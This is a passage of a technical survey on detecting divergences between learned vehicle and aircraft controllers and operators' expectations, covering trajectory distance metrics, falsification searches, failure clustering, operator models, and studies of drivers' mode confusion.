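No continuous controller matches a prediction to the last decimal place, so a test for exact agreement would report a divergence on almost every run. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, relaxed the exact ways of comparing systems, including the bisimulation that Combéfis and Pecheur adapted. Exact comparison requires that what an observer sees of two systems start and remain identical. Girard and Pappas require only that it start and remain close. Applied to mental models, a state of the machine matches a state of the mental model to within δ if:

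- the observations in the two states differ by at most δ;
- for every step the machine can take, the mental model can take a step with the same label, and the resulting states also match to within δ.

Setting δ to zero recovers the exact relation. Approximate simulation works in one direction only, so the mental model may allow more than the machine does, as in Bredereke and Lankenau's refinement. Approximate bisimulation also requires the machine to match every step of the mental model. For deterministic systems, both definitions give the same distance as comparing trajectories. An analyst with a fixed policy, a deterministic simulator and one prediction per scene can therefore run the machine and the mental model side by side and record the largest difference.

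The error bounds in such comparisons add together. If a simplified model stays within 0.5 m/s² of a policy's braking, and the driver's expectation stays within 1 m/s² of the simplified model, the policy's braking stays within 1.5 m/s² of what the driver expects. An analyst can therefore search the simplified model and allow for its error, provided that someone has established how large that error can be.

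Girard and Pappas also point out that approximate bisimulation is not an equivalence relation. With a tolerance of 5 m/s, a speed of 20 matches 24 and 24 matches 28, but 20 does not match 28. Closeness alone therefore does not sort states into groups that an analyst could call modes, as exact bisimulation does.

Their definition has no tolerance on timing, because matching steps must have the same label, and in a continuous system the label is the step's duration. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* describes how later researchers added a timing tolerance. The 2024 paper uses a version with separate limits on time and value.

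Engineers need the same pair of limits in conformance testing, which checks whether a finished product behaves like its design model. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) calls two trajectories (τ, ε)-close if every moment on either one has a moment on the other less than τ away at which the values differ by less than ε. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) connects the two approaches by deriving closeness of whole trajectories from a relation between individual states.

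This kind of closeness ignores order within the time window. With a tolerance of half a second, a car that taps its brakes twice in quick succession can count as close to one that taps them once. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) uses a stricter distance that allows time to stretch and shrink but not to run out of order. For trajectories *x* and *y*, it is

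*D*(*x*, *y*) = inf over *r* of max( sup |*r*(*t*) − *t*|, sup |*x*(*t*) − *y*(*r*(*t*))| )

Here *r* pairs each moment of one trajectory with a moment of the other. The first term is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest difference in value between paired moments. The analyst first scales time and value so that one number can measure both.

### A car that brakes late

Suppose a car with a learned controller approaches a stationary queue at 20 metres per second. The driver expects braking to begin at a gap of 50 metres. Stopping within that gap requires a steady deceleration of 20²/(2 × 50) = 4 m/s².

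In one scene, the queue ends with an ordinary car. The policy begins to brake at 46 metres, which is 0.2 seconds late, and brakes at 4.3 m/s². In another, the queue ends with a low trailer. The policy recognises the trailer only at 30 metres, so it begins to brake one second late and has to brake at 6.7 m/s².

Without a tolerance on timing, both scenes are equally far from the expectation. In each, there is a time when the driver expects braking of 4 m/s² and gets none, and the difference is never larger than that. Comparing size alone therefore cannot distinguish a delay of 0.2 seconds from a delay of one second. With both tolerances, the results are:

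| Tolerance on timing | Tolerance on braking | Ordinary car | Low trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m/s² | divergence | divergence |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | agreement | divergence |
| 1.5 s | 3 m/s² | agreement | agreement |
| 1.5 s | 1 m/s² | agreement | divergence |

Loosening either tolerance cannot turn agreement into divergence. Abbas and colleagues use this property to find the smallest tolerance at which two systems agree, fixing one tolerance and repeatedly halving the search range for the other. An analyst could report that smallest tolerance for each scene and leave the choice of acceptable tolerance to whoever is responsible for safety.

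The driver's task can determine the limit. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² at most, it needs 25 metres to stop, and the gap shrinks to that distance 1.25 seconds after the driver expects braking to begin. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to press the pedal must notice the missing braking within 0.5 seconds. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs 33 metres, which leaves the driver less than 0.1 seconds to notice. Both scenes are then divergences, although the policy and the driver's expectation have not changed.

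An analyst can also compare outcomes rather than trajectories. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), two systems can conform with respect to a specification even if their trajectories are completely different. By that standard, the trailer scene is acceptable if the specification requires only that the car stop in time. But a driver who sees no braking at 40 metres may swerve into the next lane. A measure for divergence analysis therefore has to include whatever might make the operator intervene, even when the machine would have completed the task.

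### Searching for the largest disagreement

An analyst can describe a scene by a list of numbers, such as the starting gap, the closing speed, the grip of the road and the height of the vehicle ahead. The search then becomes an optimisation problem:

1. Choose a range for each number.
2. Run the policy in the simulator and obtain the operator's expected trajectory for the same scene.
3. Compute the distance between the two.
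4. Let an optimisation program use the distances found so far to propose scenes where the distance may be larger, and repeat.

Abbas and colleagues search in this way for cases where an implementation departs from its model. They write the closeness condition as a logical formula and minimise the margin by which a run satisfies it. A negative margin means the run breaks the condition. Because the margin can have many local minima, they use methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse scene to escape a minimum.

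One of their conditions closely resembles a tolerance for mode confusion. It requires two systems that are in different modes to return to the same mode within a set time. Abbas and colleagues set this time to half a second and compared a hybrid automaton with 16 modes against 15 altered copies, using 20 guided searches of up to 500 runs for each copy. They found violations in 12 of the copies. For three of these, whose switching conditions they had changed, every search found a violation on the first run. For one copy with altered motion, the searches took 181 runs on average, and three of the 20 missed the violation even after 500 runs.

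*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) compares two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, the newer ACAS X and the older TCAS. It looks for encounters that end in a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. Such encounters are extremely rare because ACAS X is much safer overall, but the search found some. In one, an aircraft turned while climbing very rapidly. Replacing TCAS with a model of what the pilot expects would turn this search into a divergence analysis.

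Similar searches work on learned controllers. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two networks trained by reinforcement learning to drive on a simulated two-lane highway. They trained a second car to provoke collisions, then used a genetic algorithm to choose different starting positions, lanes and speeds for replaying its manoeuvres. With 4,000 evaluations each, the combined method found 60 to 70% more valid failures than training the second car alone.

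A failure counted as valid only if the second car had left a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Otherwise, the search could produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. A divergence search needs a similar filter, because an optimiser that maximises disagreement will tend towards scenes so strange that operators have no definite expectation of what will happen. The analyst can exclude these by limiting the search to scenes where people's predictions largely agree.

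### Groups of divergences in place of modes

A successful search may return hundreds of scenes, many of them nearly identical. Humeniuk and colleagues sorted about 200 distinct failures of each controller into about 12 groups. They first translated each run into a sequence of events, such as the other car cutting in, braking in the same lane, and then colliding. They measured the difference between two sequences by counting the events that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. They then linked each failure to its nearest neighbours and used a program to find densely connected groups.

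An analyst could do the same with divergences. In the braking example, the late starts might form a group of scenes in which the queue ends with a low trailer. This group can serve the same purpose as a mode in Rushby's model, since it specifies the conditions under which the driver's expectation fails, but the analyst can find it without assuming any modes. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) has a similar aim for recordings of robots in use. It gives each group of failures a plain-language name, a description and a frequency, without defining the types of failure in advance.

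A group of divergences depends on the operator as well as the machine, so it still differs from a machine mode. For example, once drivers learn that a car brakes late behind trailers, those divergences disappear even though the car's policy has not changed.

Not every group amounts to mode confusion, either. If the policy starts braking about 50 metres behind every ordinary vehicle and about 30 metres behind every low trailer, a driver who expects 50 metres behind a trailer has a mode confusion. But if the distance shrinks gradually as the vehicle ahead gets lower, the driver has an automation surprise that doesn't come from a distinct mode. The analyst can tell which is the case by running scenes with vehicles of intermediate height.

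The grouping also depends on the analyst's choices. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned their grouping to match about 100 scenes that people had sorted into seven groups, so the result partly reflects those people's judgement. This may make the result more relevant, but it also means that other analysts could get a different list.

A group is more convincing if it predicts new cases. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) searched for errors in the perceived position of a nearby vehicle that would make a self-driving truck collide with it. The researchers compressed the errors from 300 collisions with principal component analysis, found three clusters, and converted each cluster back into a typical pattern of error. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario tested, including some that differed from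 the original. This resembles the test of effect, since the researchers imposed the condition and observed the result. However, the first three components accounted for only 40% of the variation, and the search method tends to find many examples of one type of failure.

### What a clean result can establish

Suppose an analyst runs *n* scenes drawn at random and finds no divergence. If the true probability of divergence in a scene is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

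*p* = 3/*n*

If *n* independent runs produce no divergence, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*. With 300 runs the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a driver who meets 50 such scenes a day could still experience a divergence about every 20 days. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs.

The bound applies only to the policy, tolerance, operator model and distribution of scenes that the analyst used. Suppose the policy brakes late behind every low trailer, but only one simulated scene in 10,000 contains one. Then 3,000 runs have a 74% chance of including no low trailers. A driver on a farm road where one vehicle in ten is a low trailer would meet the problem in a tenth of scenes.

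Warner and colleagues' results show that random testing can miss collisions that a guided search finds. They drew position errors at random from a model of sensor noise and ran the truck 2,000 times without a collision, which puts the collision rate under that noise model below about 0.15%. They then trained two guided methods on 1,000 runs each. Over 300 further runs, one method produced collisions in 95% and the other in 3%. The second method's error patterns were about as likely under the noise model as those in ordinary random runs. Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash, because both methods were designed to select dangerous errors. The truck's planner is rule-based, not a neural network, but random testing can miss failures in any controller.

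Guided runs do not count towards *n* for the same reason. If simulated annealing finds no violation, Abbas and colleagues can say only that the probability of having missed one approaches zero as the search continues. This result does not give the probability after 500 runs. An analyst who wants both worst cases and a bound on the rate needs a guided search and a separate random sample.

A single average can also hide a cluster of errors. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, trained networks to predict whether a system would reach an unsafe state within a time limit. They sampled starting states uniformly and used statistical tests to certify the networks' overall accuracy, which was at least 99.82% for the best method on each of three benchmarks. They also measured accuracy separately in different regions of the state space to find where the predictions were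 unreliable. Someone testing the car could likewise run 3,000 scenes that all include low trailers, and would find the late braking almost immediately.

An exhaustive search like Rushby's can show that no sequence of events in the model, however improbable, leads to a disagreement. But that result covers only the model, while random sampling tests the actual policy, at least in simulation. The verification tools described earlier check actual networks exhaustively, but so far only for fairly small problems.

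### Obtaining the operator's expectations

Every comparison in these searches needs an expected trajectory, and a guided search may need thousands of them. Wang and Pinto distinguish descriptive models of humans, which explain behaviour in words, from computational models, which can be run to produce predictions, and formal models, which support proofs. The optimiser needs at least a computational model, because asking a driver about each of 4,000 scenes is impractical.

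The manual is the easiest source to use. If it says that the car starts braking 2.5 seconds before it would reach an obstacle, the expected gap is 2.5 times the closing speed, or 50 metres at 20 metres per second. This gives a definite prediction for every scene, but drivers may not have read the manual or may have learned something else from experience.

In a prediction task, a researcher shows people a recorded approach, pauses it, and asks when the car will begin to brake. People will give different answers, so the analyst should report the share of drivers for whom a scene is a divergence. A start at 46 metres is 0.7 seconds late for a driver who expects braking at 60 metres, which exceeds the half-second tolerance, but it is within the tolerance for one who expects braking at 50. The question may also create an expectation in people who had none, so the researcher should let them answer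 that they don't know.

The analyst can fit a model to a few hundred answers and use it to predict answers for new scenes. Wang and Pinto describe one such model, the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced in 1952. It uses the same cues in two regressions, one to predict a person's judgement and the other to predict the actual outcome. For the braking car, the cues might include closing speed, rain and the type of vehicle ahead. If "low trailer" strongly affects when the policy brakes but has no effect on when drivers expect it to brake, the analyst has found a candidate divergence before starting the search. A network fitted to people's answers could capture more complicated expectations, but it would add its own errors to the comparison.

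Expectations also depend on what the operator can see. *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (Vinod, Thorpe, Oishi and colleagues, 2020) studies this for continuous systems with known linear equations. It treats a display as a choice of which quantities to show, and assumes that a user can also work out how fast each displayed quantity is changing. Its "user information index" is the number of independent quantities that the user can reconstruct from the display.

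Their example is a robot that moves along a line and must stay above a minimum speed. A display of its position has an index of 3, since the user can work out the speed from changes in position and the acceleration from changes in speed. A display of speed has an index of 2. A display of acceleration alone has an index of 1 and is inadequate, because the user cannot calculate the speed without knowing the starting speed. Vinod and colleagues also require a higher index for users who trust the automation less, and look for the smallest display that meets both requirements.

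This method could identify designs with a hidden quantity like the Boeing 737's. But it assumes that users can estimate accelerations from a changing number, which people are not good at, and that the equations are linear, which they are not for a car under a learned controller. Vinod and colleagues also assume that the automation correctly follows the user's commands, which is part of what a divergence analysis has to check. The idea still applies to the trailer scene, where a driver can see the gap closing but not whether the policy has recognised the trailer. A display of recognised vehicles would let the driver notice the problem well before 30 metres.

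### Learning a system's errors, and relearning them after an update

Operators also learn from experience where a machine fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this in an online game in which paid workers sorted objects with the help of an AI named Marvin. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or pay an opportunity cost to get the correct answer another way. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average:

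0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0

To make money, workers had to learn Marvin's error boundary, the rule that separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. For example, Marvin might fail on every blue, square object. Workers more easily learned rules with fewer features and no random exceptions. If the same is true of drivers, they could more easily learn a rule that the car brakes late behind low trailers than one that depends on height, colour and the angle of the sun.

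Each game had 150 rounds. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new version failed only on objects that the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without the update. For others, the new version made errors on objects that the old one had handled correctly. Although the AI had become more accurate, these workers did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to learn a new boundary.

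Bansal and colleagues measure this effect with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. Ordinary retraining can produce low scores. They retrained a model that predicts in-hospital deaths, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, and its predictions improved but its compatibility score was only 40%. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

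The same score can be computed for a learned controller by counting scenes in which the policy stays within tolerance of the expectation. Suppose an old policy does so in 950 of 1,000 scenes and a new one in 970. Divergences fall from 50 to 30, which developers who compare only the totals would consider an improvement. But if all 30 are in scenes that the old policy handled as expected, the compatibility score is 920/950, or about 97%, and a driver who had learned all the old exceptions faces 30 new ones.

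The workers in the game could learn the pattern of errors more easily than drivers usually can. Marvin was wrong in a fifth of the rounds, and workers who accepted a wrong answer saw the consequence immediately. A driver whose car diverges in one scene out of 1,000 gets few chances to learn the pattern, and the first may be an accident. Drivers will probably have to be told about the rare divergences that the search has found.

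## Explicit modes built into or around a learned controller

Rare divergences are hard for operators to learn partly because the machine doesn't indicate them. Engineers can try to avoid this problem by giving a network explicit modes. They can build a discrete choice into the network, so that every command comes with a label, or they can put the network inside ordinary mode logic like an autopilot's. Either way, the analyst has a finite list of modes to compare with the operator's beliefs. How much the analyst can find this way depends on what the labels control.

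### A robot that shows its mode

In *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard. A joint keeps one front foot attached to the board. The robot pushes along the ground with its right legs, steps onto the board and glides. Coloured lights show which of up to three modes its controller has selected.

At each time step, a mode selector network takes a short record of observations and actions and assigns a probability to each mode. The controller then samples one mode from these probabilities. Each mode has its own prediction network, which compresses the record into a short code and uses it to predict the next observation and which feet will touch the ground. The network that moves the legs receives this code and the current observation.

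Nobody labels the modes in advance. The selector and the prediction networks train together to reduce the prediction error, so each mode comes to cover the kind of motion that its own network predicts best. Training also penalises the entropy of the mode probabilities,

*H*(*p*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

which is zero when one mode has probability 1 and largest when all modes are equally likely. This pushes the selector towards definite choices. Liu and colleagues set only the maximum number of modes. The prediction error was highest with a single mode, fell when they allowed two, and hardly improved beyond three.

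On the real robot, the lights were red while it glided, green while its right front foot was in the air between board and ground, and blue while its right legs pushed. These match the phases a spectator would pick out. The main text supports the match with plots of joint angles coloured by mode, but does not report a rate of agreement over many runs. The red and blue lights may largely reflect a command from the engineers, which would make the match less surprising, because a clock signal sets when the robot should glide and when it should push, and each phase has its own rewards in training.

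The label has less control over the robot than someone watching the lights might think. It selects a prediction network, but a single network moves the legs in all three modes. An experimenter could test whether the mode affects behaviour by forcing the selector into its pushing mode during a glide and checking whether the legs start to push. The robot succeeded in every run on smooth floors and carpet but in only 60% of runs on uneven ground, and an operator would most need the lights to be right in the runs that failed.

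### Blending networks and switching between them

A mixture of experts lets the discrete choice influence the commands more directly. It contains several subnetworks, the experts, and a gate that decides how much each contributes. D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *SAC-MoE*, trained one to drive a simulated racing car over patches of road with different grip, which the car cannot sense directly. The policy splits its encoding of the observation into eight pieces. For each piece, the gate scores four experts, keeps the two with the highest scores, and blends their outputs in proportion:

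*y* = α*y*₁ + (1 − α)*y*₂

The gate makes discrete choices, but they don't give a usable label. There are six ways to choose two experts from four, so eight pieces allow 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) combinations, and α varies continuously within each. In a second task, a simulated two-legged walker, the experts' shares changed with the friction of the ground, and similar friction produced similar shares, which looks more like a gradual scale than a set of distinct modes.

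A policy that switches outright between networks would be easier to interpret, and D'Souza and colleagues tested one. They trained a separate network for each of three grip levels and gave the car the current surface type at every moment. On tracks that combined low, medium and high grip, this car crashed in essentially every test run. A single ordinary network crashed in 73% of runs and the mixture in 40%, although neither received surface information. In a simpler example, the switching car sometimes got stuck at the border between two surfaces, flipping between two networks whose commands conflicted.

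Each of those networks was trained on only one surface and never on handovers, so the result does not rule out switching in general. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) designed the handovers explicitly. Their simulated model car drives on tracks made of five types of segment, each of which is a mode: straights, 90-degree left and right turns, and sharper 120-degree left and right turns. One network drives the straights and the 90-degree turns and another drives the sharp turns, with the inputs and steering mirrored for left turns.

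For each mode, they used Verisig, the tool that translates networks into hybrid systems, to prove that a car entering the segment within a small range of positions, angles and speeds leaves it within a matching range and never hits a wall. Every exit range fits inside the entry range of whatever segment comes next, so the car is safe on any sequence of the five segments, however long. The entry range was only about 8 centimetres wide, and each turn needed a thousand separate checks, which took about 6 to 12 hours each on average. The researchers also trained single networks on a whole track, but none of them completed a safe lap.

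The car doesn't know the track in advance, so it infers its mode from laser distance readings. If *q*ₖ is the mode at step *k* and *o*ₖ is the reading, then

- *q*ₖ = *q*ₖ₋₁ as long as an exit detector finds that the car is still in the same segment;
- *q*ₖ = μ(*o*ₖ) once it finds that the car has left, where μ is a network that identifies the new segment.

This rule stores the mode from one step to the next, as an autopilot does. The stored mode is sometimes wrong, because a sharp turn can look the same as a straight when the corner is beyond the laser's range. The safety proof allows for these errors because it covers the whole controller, including the networks that infer the mode. But it doesn't protect a passenger from being misled by a display of the mode. At the entrance to a sharp turn, the display might correctly show that the controller is in "straight" mode, and the passenger would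 probably take this to mean that the road ahead is straight.

### Labels that limit the command

A label has the firmest hold on behaviour when it restricts the command itself. Kirsch, Sgadari and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks*, trained a controller for a simulated heating network with a gas boiler, an electric boiler and a hot-water store. Every five minutes, one recurrent network decides whether the store should charge, hold or discharge, and another proposes a water flow for each active option. The command is

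*u* = *s*₁*u*₁ + *s*₂*u*₂ + *s*₃*u*₃

where one of the *s* values is 1 and the others are 0. The flow must lie between 0.25 and 0.5 kilograms per second in one direction for charging and in the other for discharging, and it is exactly zero on hold. The controller therefore cannot command a flow while its label is "hold". Nobody has to test whether the label matches the command, because the design guarantees it.

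When the controller switches depends on its training as well as its design. Kirsch and colleagues trained two versions that differed only in whether training added random noise to the scores behind each discrete choice. Over two simulated days, running the heating network cost about 146 euros with the version trained with noise and 149 with the other. But the version trained with noise turned the electric boiler's power on or off a median of 4 times, compared with 51.5 for the other. Without noise, nearly half of the scores for the boiler's on/off choices lay close to the switching threshold, so small changes in conditions could flip the choice. Training with noise penalized scores near the threshold, which pushed them away from it.

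An operator could easily keep track of four switches that follow the price of electricity, but fifty would be much harder to anticipate, even though the labels are the same. Building modes into a network therefore doesn't guarantee that they persist or that they matter. Both versions left the electric boiler's flow valve open all the time, so one of the built-in on/off choices never changed.

The trained controller cut costs by 30% compared with a conventional set of rules, but anyone could read those rules to see when they would switch. In the trained version, the switching conditions are spread over the parameters of a recurrent network. An analyst therefore knows the modes but can't read the conditions for switching between them, which is like having the MD-88's list of pitch modes without the six rules that connect them.

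### The previous advisory in ACAS Xu

An analyst can sometimes check learned transitions directly, as with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its developers computed a table of scores for each advisory in each situation. The table took up too much memory for an aircraft's computers, so researchers trained neural networks to replace it.

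There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds) and scores the five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the best score, and that advisory helps select the network for the next step.

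The previous advisory is a named, discrete state that a remote pilot can see, so an analyst can list the five states just as Rushby listed the pitch modes. Two aircraft in the same position relative to an intruder can receive different advisories because one of them was already turning left. The networks determine the transitions between states, and each network has only 300 hidden units, few enough for verification tools to handle.

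*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked several properties of these networks. Under one property, if the previous advisory was weak left and there is plenty of time before the aircraft lose vertical separation, the network should either repeat the weak left or declare the aircraft clear of conflict. The tool found an input for which the network did neither. Divergence analysis looks for this kind of transition, because a pilot who expected the turn to continue or end would receive some other instruction. The tool does the job that Murφ did for the MD-88, except that it has to search a continuous range of inputs within each state.

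### Mode logic around a learned driver

In driver assistance, the modes are usually outside the network. A car with a learned controller still needs a way to turn the system off, standby and engaged states, and a procedure for handing control back to the driver. Engineers write this logic by hand, so an analyst can search it the same way as an autopilot's mode logic.

Byrnes and Sturton did this in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness* for the 2018 international standard on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance behind the car in front. The standard's modes are Off, Standby, Speed Control, Following, Hold (stopped behind another car), Override (the driver is pressing the accelerator) and Error.

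To find possible confusions, they did not need a separate mental model. They started from design flaws that Leveson and colleagues had linked to mode confusion and wrote, for each flaw, a property that a system without it would have. Three of the properties compare two copies of the system. If the copies agree on certain information, they must also agree on the next mode. A model checker then listed every violation:

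| Property | What it requires | Violations | Possibly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Same mode, driver input, surroundings and internal variables lead to the same next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | The same, but counting only the internal variable the driver can see, which is speed | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | Same mode and same driver input lead to the same next mode | 8 | 8 |
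| Direct mode changes only | Without driver input, the mode stays the same | 24 | 18 |
| Total | | 116 | 62 |

A system that breaks determinism also breaks the next two properties, so Byrnes and Sturton counted each violation only once. They traced the violations to seven ambiguities in the standard. For example, the driver may press the cancel button just as the car in front slows down. The standard does not specify whether the system should go to Standby, because of the button, or to Following, because of the other car. In another case, the system switches from Hold to Standby when a hidden timer runs out, so a driver waiting behind a stopped car may believe the system is still controlling the car.

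To judge which violations were dangerous, they simulated a driver who acts on the wrong mode and corrects the mistake after 1.5 seconds. The car travels between two others, which may brake or accelerate, and the driver wants either to continue straight or to change lanes. A violation counts as dangerous if the confusion shrinks the set of starting conditions from which the driver avoids a crash. This criterion is strict because losing a single starting condition is enough, and the cars start only 4.5 metres apart, a gap of 0.15 seconds at 30 metres per second. The figure of 62 therefore counts cases worth examining, not how often drivers would crash.

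The figures also describe the standard, not any particular car. A manufacturer has to decide what the cancel button does when the car in front slows, and that decision removes the violation of determinism. Violations that involve automatic mode changes are more likely to remain in real cars, because the system needs some of those changes. For example, cruise control that never switched to Following by itself would be of little use in traffic. Byrnes and Sturton suggest that the display should make these changes clear.

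This search works unchanged for a car with a learned driver. It depends only on what moves the system from one mode to another, not on how the system drives within each mode, so engineers could replace the speed controller with a network without changing any transitions. The crash analysis is harder to transfer because it needs equations for how the car moves in each mode. With a network in the loop, the analyst would face the limits of current verification tools or have to rely on simulation.

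Even the outer logic can depend on learned components. The BMW 740d manual lists about thirty conditions for the car's most automated mode, Personal Pilot. Some are simple, such as a fastened seat belt or a speed below 60 km/h. Others depend on perception, such as whether the car detects the lane boundaries or an unusual traffic situation. An analyst can treat the loss of such a condition as an event that may happen at any time. The search will then cover every take-over request the car could issue, along with some it never would. However, it can't show which situations on the road trigger these requests.

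### What drivers get wrong about the modes

Some drivers don't know which modes their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 owners of recent cars in the United States. According to a catalogue of standard equipment, all of the cars had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, but 17.1% of the owners believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control and 29.4% believed it lacked lane keeping assistance. A driver who doesn't know about a function can still switch it on by accident.

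Others know the modes but misunderstand them. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) explained two levels of automation to 16 drivers, who then used both in a Volvo on a public highway near Gothenburg. At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising until the car signals for help. Level 2 was the car's own system, but Level 3 was simulated by a person driving from a hidden position in the back seat, a method called Wizard-of-Oz.

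They still recorded 25 cases of mode confusion, in eight of the drivers, and attributed 24 to misunderstandings of what each level was for. Some drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road at Level 3, while others made the more dangerous mistake of letting go of the wheel at Level 2. Each driver tried two displays, one of which gave more explicit information about the active level and the driver's responsibilities. Confusion occurred 15 times with the more explicit display and 10 times with the simpler one. The sample is too small to show that the explicit display made things worse, but it clearly didn't prevent mode confusion.

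Rushby would probably not classify most of these cases as mode confusion. A driver who sees that Level 3 is active and still believes it requires supervision has identified the right mode but has the wrong model of it. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV uses "general mode confusion" for not understanding how a system works or what the user should do, and "transient mode confusion" for not knowing whether a system is on. Showing the mode more clearly can help with transient confusion, but general confusion requires better training or fewer levels that look alike.

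Drivers can also be temporarily confused. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Dutch research organisation TNO, includes SWOV's distinction and reviews earlier road studies. In one of these studies, drivers of a Tesla Model S believed the car was steering itself when it was only controlling its speed or not assisting at all. They often noticed their mistake only when the researchers asked them about it or the car did something unexpected.

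TNO's own tests show that the transitions can be hard to learn, even for people who study them professionally. Before driving a BMW 740d, the researchers used its manual to diagram what moves the car from one mode to another. According to the manual, the car offers hands-free driving automatically when conditions are suitable, so they assumed that it would switch by itself. On the road, the display showed that hands-free driving was ready, but the mode began only when the driver let go of the steering wheel. The mental model they got from the manual was therefore wrong, as it was for the Boeing 737.

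Another test came closer to the MD-88 incident. A driver had just engaged Personal Pilot in a slow queue when the traffic ahead began to speed up. The conditions for the mode were no longer met, so the car issued a take-over request. The driver saw the gap ahead grow and pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. In this mode the accelerator has no effect unless the car detects a grip on the wheel, and the driver was touching it too lightly. The behaviour complies with the United Nations regulation for such systems. Other drivers in the tests had no difficulty with take-over requests when they did not urgently need to accelerate or brake.

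In Bredereke and Lankenau's terms, the car blocked an event that must be possible in the driver's mental model. A search could have found this problem without a road test, because the rule about holding the wheel is written down. The search would need only the active mode, whether the car detects a grip, and a mental model in which pressing the accelerator always speeds up the car.

### Surprises within a single mode

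None of these confusions depends on how the car drives once a mode is active. In the Volvo study, they could not have come from a learned driver, since a person drove the car at Level 3. A car that brakes late behind low trailers is a different problem, because it stays in the engaged mode throughout, the display is correct, and the driver knows which function is active. A search of the mode logic would find no disagreement at any point in the approach.

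Tesla users have described both kinds of problem. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 of them for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. With Autopilot, drivers became complacent over time, and some misunderstood the function and used it on roads it was not designed for. With Full Self-Driving Beta, which also drove on city streets, drivers found supervision stressful because they had to be ready for the car to do something unsafe at any moment. Knowing that the function was active did not help them predict what it would do next. The interviews took place before Tesla moved its city driving to an end-to-end network, which turns camera images into driving decisions without hand-written rules.

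Engineers could respond by dividing the engaged mode into smaller ones, for example by labelling whether the car has recognised the vehicle ahead. This works if the label corresponds to the condition that changes the braking. But a label may instead describe which internal network is active or what the controller has inferred about the road, as with the skateboarding robot and the model car. Even a correct label for the active network doesn't show how that network will respond to an unusual scene.

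How well a driver can learn a learned controller's habits also depends on whether the controller repeats them. An engineer could send the car towards the same queue many times, in similar traffic and weather, and record where it begins to brake. With a tolerance of half a second at 20 metres per second, a single prediction covers braking points up to 10 metres either side, a range of 20 metres. If the recorded points were spread over 30 metres, no single prediction could be right every time, whatever the display showed. The engineer would then have to find the condition that separates early braking from late braking, or make the network's behaviour more consistent.
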